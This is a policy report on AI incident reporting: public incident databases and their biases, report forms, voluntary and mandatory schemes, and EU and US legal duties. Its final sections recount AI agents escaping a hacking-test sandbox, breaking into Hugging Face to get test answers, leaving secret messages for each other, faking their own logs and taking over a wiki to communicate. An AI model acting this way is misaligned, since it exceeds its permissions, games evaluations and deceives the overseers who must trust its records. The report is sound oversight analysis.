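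That example is hypothetical, but the Kosovo search is real evidence of the language bias. Local media had already reported those cases, some of them in 2025, but they entered the database only when an editor searched for them. The database also depends on a small group of readers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people sent 4,932, or 84%. Most of the contributors who described their methods said they submit stories they happen to come across. Some search actively and translate foreign coverage, and in November 2026 the database's front page included cases from Slovenia, Japan and Taiwan. English-language coverage is still easier for most contributors to find.

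Private harms are much harder to find, because no local newspaper has reported them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users came to them for support. They combined the estimated number of US users with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and with its data on how often its models responded badly.

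A search of the AI Incident Database for the same year found 12 matching records. Six described individual people, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches, but removing duplicates and general articles left only three individual cases.

The estimate of 4 million is rough, because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT's, and because a bad answer does not always injure anyone. But even if the figure were 1,000 times too high, there would be 4,000 such conversations, more than 600 for each individual case in the AI Incident Database. The most likely reason for the gap is that these conversations are private and become news when someone dies or a family sues.

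The omissions at the hypothetical hospital would probably not reach a public database either, because the nurses who corrected the notes might not consider them an AI failure worth reporting, and the notes are confidential.

### Which harms recur

With these biases in mind, the records are still a good guide to which kinds of reported harm keep coming back. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents from May to July 2026 into ten groups:

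| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 8 |
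| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Many of these resemble patterns in earlier roundups. MIT's tracker shows a similar pattern, with more than a third of 1,498 incidents labelled under malicious actors and misuse. This is not fully independent support, because the tracker labels the AI Incident Database's own records. Fraud also attracts journalists because it leaves behind victims, police reports and sometimes trials, whereas a pricing algorithm that slightly overcharges a million people leaves very little for them to find. The five incidents in the last row therefore don't show that economic harm is rare.

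*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports in the OECD's own, much larger monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health. It measures each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds that some shares rise, some fall and others fluctuate. A theme's share can fall while its number of reports grows, so a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

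The number of AI incidents in the news has risen, but so has the amount of AI news. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents had stayed a stable share of all AI-related events. By November the monitor's own page described the share as having fallen. The share is a useful check on raw totals, but it doesn't measure safety, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without preventing any harm.

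### What a count can support

A single well-documented record is enough to show that a kind of harm exists. For example, one such record would show a sceptical legislator that criminals use cloned voices to steal from people, and the databases contain dozens of these cases.

Incident records can also give a minimum for the amount of harm, but a firm minimum requires reading the records first. A raw total may include duplicates, forecasts and false allegations, and the 77 OECD matches on self-harm yielded three cases. Mengesha and colleagues call the recorded number a "hard lower bound" because actual harm can't be smaller than recorded harm, but that is too strong for a raw total. For most harms, though, under-reporting probably outweighs these errors, so that even a raw total is below the true number.

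The number of records in a database doesn't show how many people were harmed, because a single record can cover a few victims or thousands. One incident in the AI Incident Database is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, while another involves one couple whom scammers reportedly asked to pay a fake vet bill for their missing puppy. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the harm in the self-harm records, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records that gave general accounts.

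Yearly totals are also unreliable because editors keep adding old cases. In the summer of 2026, they added a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake-warning failure from 2023. Our World in Data charts the database's totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* and warns that figures for past years may change. The most recent year is usually the least complete, so a fall at the end of such a chart may disappear as editors add more cases.

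Readers also can't tell from the totals which country or company has the worst record, because the totals depend on where editors looked and how many people use each product. A lack of records is very weak evidence of safety. If the hospital had searched the databases before it bought its assistant and found no records of missing blood-thinner warnings, it would have learned only that nobody had reported one publicly.

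## What a report should contain and why anyone would file one

Public databases are thin partly because the people who know most about an AI failure seldom contribute to them. An incident report can fill that gap because it comes from someone with direct knowledge of the failure and goes to a body that can act on it. What the report should contain depends on the action that body might take.

An official deciding whether to investigate needs to know only what happened, how bad it was, which system was involved and whom to call. A warning to other hospitals with the same discharge-note assistant has to arrive quickly, name the product and model version, and explain how to check for the fault, but it can leave out the name of the hospital where the patient bled. Statisticians can wait longer, but they need the same categories in every report and some measure of how much people used the system.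 Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on which of these jobs a report should do, and they see this as the reason existing forms differ so much.

A report to an authority doesn't by itself warn anyone else. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, describes incident reporting as a one-way notice from a company to an authority after an event, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments aimed at prevention. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about exploitable flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Few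 details of how they use the agreement are public, and it probably wouldn't cover a missing blood-thinner warning.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, gives an example of a report that may teach other companies nothing. OpenAI notified the EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the EU rules didn't require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

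### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its goal;
- who files reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights;
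- whether it covers only harm, or near misses and hazards too;
- whether filing is compulsory;
- who learns the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next.

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that both help people learn from failures and hold somebody responsible for them, because people stop volunteering reports once reporting leads to fines. The table simplifies the pattern in their cases.

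| Choice | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who files, and with whom | Staff and companies, often with a body that can't punish them | Companies and the public, with a regulator |
| How far the danger got | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly grave harm |
| Compulsory or not | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory for companies |
| Reporter's identity | Often confidential | Known to the regulator, at least for companies |
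| What happens next | The recipient shares lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

An industry can run compulsory and voluntary reporting systems side by side. US aviation requires reports of certain accidents and also has several voluntary schemes for its staff.

The cases also show why it helps to take reports from many kinds of people. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), most of them through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Knowledge of AI failures is probably more scattered than knowledge of these collisions.

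Vague rules about what to report let companies avoid reporting. When US rules didn't make clear which documents carmakers had to hand over about safety defects, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the same faults. Some states' data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

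Complaints of identity theft also fell, by 10.1% on average, where companies had to report breaches to a state's attorney general. Reporting duties may therefore reduce harm as well as record it, possibly because companies take more care to prevent breaches when they know they will have to disclose them.

Wei and Heim chose industries that already had strong reporting systems, so their cases show how reporting works once it is established. The cases are weaker evidence that it would become established in AI, and the study doesn't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

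### Five forms compared

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for AI systems in sensitive uses. The Commission published a second form, for the most capable general-purpose models, on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists what such a report must contain.

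Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) developed the OECD's form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, proposes components that regulators could adapt to their own sectors. The newest form is the template by Sidhu and colleagues.

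| Form | Timeline | System | Cause | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (draft) | Start, end and detection, and when the company knew it had to report | EU database number, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | Likely cause in free text, root causes in the final report | Boxes for kinds of harm; number of users affected |
| EU, general-purpose models | Start and end, or best approximations | The model | Chain of events first, root-cause analysis later | The harm and the people it affected |
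| Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Date of first known occurrence, optional | Name and version, optional | Compulsory choice from a list | Type and severity compulsory, numbers optional |
| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Start and end | Developer's documents on the system, the model and the training data | Technical and other factors, separately | Seven measures, including duration and whether the harm can be put right |
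| Sidhu and colleagues | Start, detection and end, with a label for certainty | Name and version of each model involved | Suspected factors, separate from the description | Users and non-users, counted separately |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that even an incident's "end date" is ambiguous, since it could mean the day somebody repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Their template defines it as the day the system returned to normal functioning. In the hospital case, that could be months before or after the patient recovers.

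The Commission's draft for high-risk systems resembles a form for physical products, with its batch numbers and firmware versions. The software firm behind the discharge-note assistant could complete the system section with its own product name and version, without mentioning the underlying language model. An official would then not learn from the report that the model had changed. The template by Sidhu and colleagues avoids this because the reporter fills in a separate system section for each system that may have contributed.

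The seven compulsory questions on the OECD's form cover the title, the description, the AI's link to the incident, the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, so a report can be complete without identifying the product. But the reporter must choose how the AI system relates to the incident from options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". An early report should instead require the product's name and make the question about cause optional, because a nurse, for example, can read the name off the screen but can only guess at the cause.

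The two Commission forms leave the root cause to a later report, which seems better. But Sidhu and colleagues say that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative answers. They therefore have the reporter first describe the system's observable behaviour without explaining it, then list suspected factors in a separate box. The description is still usable if the suspicion proves wrong.

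The forms also differ in who is counted as affected. The Commission's draft for high-risk systems has a box for the number of users affected, but the users of the discharge-note assistant are nurses and doctors, so a reporter who takes the box literally might enter zero even though a patient bled. Dixon and Frase want reports to state whether the people affected were users. They also include factors that other forms leave out, such as whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out of it.

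Neither the Commission's draft nor the OECD's form has a field for how many times people used the system. The OECD's closest field is breadth of deployment, with options ranging from a pilot project to use across several sectors and countries. That would distinguish a trial on one ward from a national launch, but it wouldn't let anyone calculate omissions per 10,000 notes.

### Filing in stages

A company rarely knows the cause of an incident within days. The workshop slides warn against deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. Staged reporting is one solution, in which the first report contains what the reporter knows and later reports correct it. For general-purpose models, act legal explains that the first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the response and any recommendations to the authorities. The company notes any missing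 facts. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Root-cause analysis and related patterns, such as data on near misses, can come later.

The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has a box for the type of report, and one option is a final report on an event that proved not to be reportable. This lets a company that is unsure whether an event is reportable file early and withdraw later with an explanation. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the receiving body gives the first report an ID that links later reports to it. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

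Suppose the hospital uses that template. It started using the assistant on 1 January, the model company updated its model on 14 March, and the patient came back bleeding on 9 December. The hospital files a report three days later. By 8 January it has collected the nurses' records of their corrections, and the software firm has supplied the model's version history.

| Field | Initial report, 12 December | Follow-up, 8 January |
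|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 December, when the patient went home (estimated) | 20 February, the first omission on record (estimated) |
| Detection date | 9 December (known) | 20 February, when a nurse corrected that note (known) |
| End date | Unknown | Unknown |
| What the system did | Left the blood-thinner warning out of one note | Left it out of 14 notes in 50,000 |
| Systems involved | The assistant; language model, version unknown | The assistant; language model, with its versions before and after 14 March |
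| Impact | One non-user injured (known) | The same; nurses corrected the other 13 notes |
| Suspected factors | User behaviour: a nurse missed the omission | User behaviour and possibly a model issue: 2 omissions in 10,000 notes before the update, 12 in 40,000 after it |

The initial report on its own suggests that a nurse was careless. A database that stored only first reports would probably list this case and every similar one under human error. The first report is still useful because it identifies the assistant and the missing warning, so other hospitals could start checking their own notes the same week.

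The follow-up moves the start of the incident back by more than nine months and adds the model as a possible cause. It doesn't establish that the update caused anything, so a final report would have to wait until the firm had tested both versions. It also shows that hospital staff had noticed the fault in February, which is awkward for the hospital.

The template requires the model's version but has no label for "unknown", although a hospital is especially unlikely to know the version. The hospital would have to write "unknown" in a box meant for a version number.

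### Combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed that the US combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Reports would go to an independent body outside the companies, such as a government agency or professional association. One authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies and other organisations would adapt to their own fields. In the later paper, Dixon and Frase make reporting mandatory for incidents and near misses and voluntary for hazards. Members of the public would get a shorter form. A separate agency, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, would investigate significant incidents to find what wasn't evident when the report was filed.

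Wei and Heim's figures support combining these channels. Device manufacturers with a legal duty to report file about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration, so the requirement does produce reports. But a duty that covers only major harm would miss most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Staff are often the only people who see the harmless incidents, and they need somewhere to report them.

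The main problem is duplication. The nurse, the software firm and the patient might each report the same bleed, and a careless count would record three incidents. Several agencies can also require reports of the same event on different forms. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. One remedy is a single entry point, such as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. A shared incident ID would let recipients recognise reports of the same event.

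The duty to report near misses, which GovAI also argues for, is the weakest part of the proposal. Dixon and Frase leave hazards out of mandatory reporting because large numbers of reports could overwhelm the system, and near-miss reports could do the same. Wei and Heim found that most near-miss reporting in other industries is voluntary. Voluntary reporting seems the better starting point for AI too, except for a few especially dangerous kinds of near miss.

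### Why pilots report their own mistakes

People don't like to create evidence against themselves, which makes voluntary reporting difficult. A pilot who makes a mistake that nobody else notices can keep quiet. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) makes reporting less risky. The FAA can penalise pilots, so it had NASA, which can't, run the scheme. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, and the FAA can't use a report in enforcement action, with certain exceptions.

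Immunity for pilots who file reports has to have limits, because otherwise a reckless pilot could escape any penalty by filing first. Within those limits, the FAA can't use a report against the pilot who filed it, but it can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1975 and regularly sends safety warnings back to the people who fly. Some of the information in its reports was not available from any other source.

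Confidentiality alone doesn't explain this success. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the scheme and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. In aviation, the FAA had involved the industry early in the design.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join such a scheme as readily as airlines did. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. AI causes harm in many industries, so the scheme would have to handle far more kinds of reporter. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. If an AI regulator copied the FAA's close relationship with airlines, the arrangement might also look like regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

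A pilot who files a report mainly worries about the FAA, which can promise not to use the report against the pilot. An engineer at an AI company may worry about losing their job, while the company worries about lawsuits, competitors and regulators in several countries. No single agency can promise protection from all of these.

The comparison with aviation works better within a single profession. Nurses and doctors who notice faults in AI tools are in much the same position as pilots, because they know what went wrong on the ward and may have contributed to the mistake themselves. A confidential reporting scheme for clinicians could collect a lot of useful information without any AI company's cooperation, but the people running it would still need the company's records to find out why a model failed.

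The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it, unlike the recipient of an anonymous one. Anonymity may encourage frightened people to report, although Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems. It also makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible, so it fits badly with staged reporting. Confidentiality is usually the better choice for staff, with anonymity as an option for those who would otherwise report nothing.

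### Whether a candid report should be safe from the courts

The hospital's follow-up shows why lawyers might advise against candour. It records that a nurse noticed the fault in February, which a patient suing over a bleed in December could use as evidence. Hoefer sees this risk in candid reports, and a company can respond to it by writing less. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear that a court will see them, which harms investigators as well as plaintiffs.

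The weakest protection is a disclaimer. The Commission's draft for high-risk systems includes a notice that filing a report is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or contributed to the incident. The Commission similarly says that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal comments that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, it only keeps the filing itself from being treated as a confession and doesn't cover the facts in the report.

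A safe harbour, which is a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions, goes further. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting framework. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports. The best evidence that such protection would help comes from a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite. In it, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were safe from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey recorded only what individual doctors said they would do, and companies may behave differently because they also keep quiet to protect trade secrets and reputations.

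The strongest objection is that the protection could harm the victim. Product manufacturers have used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep defects from the public, and a badly drafted safe harbour would give them another way to do so. If the rule protects only the text written for the report, the patient can still demand the discharge note, the medication chart and the nurses' own records from February, and is no worse off than if the hospital had never reported. If the rule covers every document attached to a report, a company could withhold its most embarrassing emails by attaching them.

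A safe harbour that removed all consequences of reporting could also weaken deterrence, because the consequences of breach reports may have led companies to take more care of customers' data.

The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest for near misses. Nobody was injured, so a safe harbour would deprive few people of a claim, and Wei and Heim find agreement in the research literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. For deaths and serious injuries, it makes more sense to penalise companies that fail to report and to protect, at most, the wording of the report. Nobody has tested either arrangement on AI companies, so GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot.

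### Reports from ordinary users

People who have trouble with a product usually complain to whoever sold it to them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. The poll wasn't about AI, but users of AI products probably behave similarly. A patient harmed by a discharge note would go to the hospital and would be unlikely to write to the company behind the language model.

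In 2025 Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for users or the public to report harm, and that the existing forms didn't always record what harm had occurred. China already requires providers of generative AI services to set up complaint channels.

Public reports can add to what professionals know. A study of an emergency department found that healthcare staff were the best source for identifying new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers also helped identify some. Other research in Wei and Heim's review suggests that products become safer when the public can report directly to a regulator, particularly one that can act on the reports. However, complaints about price or slow service may make the few about safety hard to find.

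Ordinary users may also struggle with forms written for experts. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report incidents. The OECD's form lets people say they were affected by an incident, but they must still attach supporting material and choose how the AI was involved. Dixon and Frase suggest that a public form could require only a description of what happened, the AI system and the circumstances.

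To fill in even this short form, a person has to know that an AI system was involved, and the patient who bled may not. The hospital could print on the note that an AI system was involved, along with the assistant's name and a telephone number for reporting mistakes. Staff who took the call could look up the model version.

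## Legal duties to report

Companies can often keep AI failures to themselves, but a few laws require them to report a narrow set of events. The EU's AI Act contains two such duties and California's SB 53 contains a third. New York and Illinois will add their own at the start of 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the EU Act, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the Californian law.

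| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model |
| Trigger | A serious incident with a likely causal link to the system | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
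| Recipient | A national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| What the public sees | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | No access to the reports |
| Maximum penalty | Mostly set by each country | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

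A market surveillance authority is a national regulator that polices products on sale. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### What Article 73 requires now

Article 73 probably obliges nobody to report anything at present, although it looks like the broadest of the three duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which are AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, or in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 along with the Act's other remaining provisions (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

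The duty falls only on providers of "high-risk" systems, but the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system on sale today falls under this rule. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change. A discharge-note assistant that a private hospital bought this year might therefore stay outside Article 73 as long as its design does not change significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

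All of this is inferred from the wording, and neither the Commission nor a court appears to have confirmed it. A national authority could argue that the Act already describes high-risk systems clearly enough for Article 73 to work. A cautious provider may prefer to report a death anyway.

Official guidance might have settled the point, but no final version seems to have appeared. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still taking comments on a draft that November. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the draft clarifies definitions, gives examples and explains how Article 73 relates to other legal duties. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

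### How the duty would work at the hospital

Suppose the postponed rules were in force and the assistant counted as high-risk. The software firm, as provider, would have to report the bleed to the authority in the country where it happened. The report would be due as soon as the firm had established that the assistant probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after it learned of the injury. If it learned on 9 December, when the patient came back to hospital, the deadline would be 24 December, or 19 December if the patient had died.

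Where applicable, the 15 days can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that waited a week before calling the firm might use up about half of the firm's time to report. The hospital did not have the nurses' records and the model's version history until 8 January, so the firm's first report would be incomplete. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report if a complete one follows.

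The firm would then have to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it had told the authorities, its investigation could not alter the assistant in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that an engineer could destroy by experimenting with the assistant's instructions. The authority would have seven days to take appropriate measures and would have to notify the Commission immediately.

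The authority might still get stuck because the firm doesn't know how the underlying model works. Under the amended Act, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office for help, and the office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

Penalties for failing to report depend on the country and on who supervises the system. Article 73 isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so each country sets its own penalty. But the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can impose fines of that size for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not on the list. A company that puts its own model in a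 high-risk product could therefore face a much larger fine for failing to report than a company that uses someone else's model.

### Sector rules that already apply

If the assistant were legally a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the bleed would fall under the EU's separate rules for devices. Providers in some other sectors with equivalent reporting duties get the same exemption. This avoids duplicate reports, but some of the most obvious AI injuries will be reported to device regulators and counted there.

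In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact, and it has published the resulting data. Companies must report these crashes whether or not the software was to blame, so the data include crashes that another driver caused. Under Article 73, by contrast, the provider has to judge whether a causal link is reasonably likely, so it could avoid reporting by concluding that its software did nothing wrong.

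### General-purpose models in the EU

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Article 55 covers only those with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones. Its deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice gives a number of days for each kind of event. act legal lists them as follows:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
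- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Article 73 has no equivalent to the 5-day category, which lets the AI Office learn of a security breach before anyone has worked out whether it caused other kinds of serious harm.

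Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include ordering corrective measures, asking a provider to withdraw a model in serious cases, and imposing fines for intentional or negligent breaches. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to send each other messages. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

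### Three American states with one definition

California's reporting duty covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under the act if they don't. The attorney general can sue for the penalty, but private citizens cannot.

The act exempts the reports from California's public records law, according to *SB 53*, a digest of the bill. The Office of Emergency Services sends its own report to the legislature and the governor, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts the confidentiality of the companies' reports with another Californian law, which requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember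 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of news could mean that there were no incidents, that companies didn't report them, or that the public can't see the reports.

Two other features could make the law more useful than its narrow trigger suggests. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. These summaries could warn officials about a dangerous unreleased model before an incident occurs.

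New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than New York's law by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

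As Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An event will therefore trigger either all three laws or none. The consistency benefits companies, but any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

California's law also allows the Office of Emergency Services to recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's, even if the federal reports are not sent to California.

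### The voluntary federal side

No such federal rule exists yet. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published on 16 October 2026 are voluntary. According to National Law Review, the ten practices fall into five stages, each with specific steps.

| Stage | Practices | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. | Give each agent only the access that its task needs |
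| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Set up "canaries" to catch agents that have escaped |
| Respond | 5. Collect and keep evidence. 6. Shut the activity down. | Pause similar agents as well |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell the owner of any system the agent broke into on its way to another target |

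The agencies assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls placed on them. They advise companies to have people verify the key facts of an incident and to cross-check with models from a different family, presumably because a closely related model might share the same fault. For incidents during training, they warn against repairs that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

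The practices tell companies to meet their legal reporting duties first. Companies can then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a description of the damaged computers alone would omit this.

The document states that it is not legal guidance, but National Law Review expects it to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts agree, a company that ignored the practices would have a harder time defending itself after an accident, so companies might follow them even if no statute requires it.

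A second federal effort may be less voluntary. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report hacks and other incidents to the government. Hoefer notes that the force is also concerned with jailbreaks, which the October practices don't cover. According to his account in early November, the reporting process had yet to be designed. The demand puts pressure on companies that sell to the government, but it isn't a law that sets a deadline and a fine.

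MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for its own planned guidance either, including its work on how companies should share evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident under each law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers.

California officials concluded that they were not entitled to a report on the hack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

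Three of the four categories in the definition clearly do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The remaining category covers deception, which Arnold and Llerena divide into three tests.

The first test is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. New evidence came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an investigation. According to Mission Local's account of METR's findings, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs would meet the test on almost any reading of deception.

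The incident also arguably meets the second test, that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception.

The third test, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest. Every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage a little, and Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with no injuries and limited costs far from mass casualties. Someone could reply that about 700 agents joined the attack without human instructions. Snow's conclusion was defensible, but he gave it before the investigators published their findings, and the first test looks different now. Under this clause, a developer has to establish deception and a higher catastrophic risk before it owes the state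 a report, but Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are meant to establish such facts.

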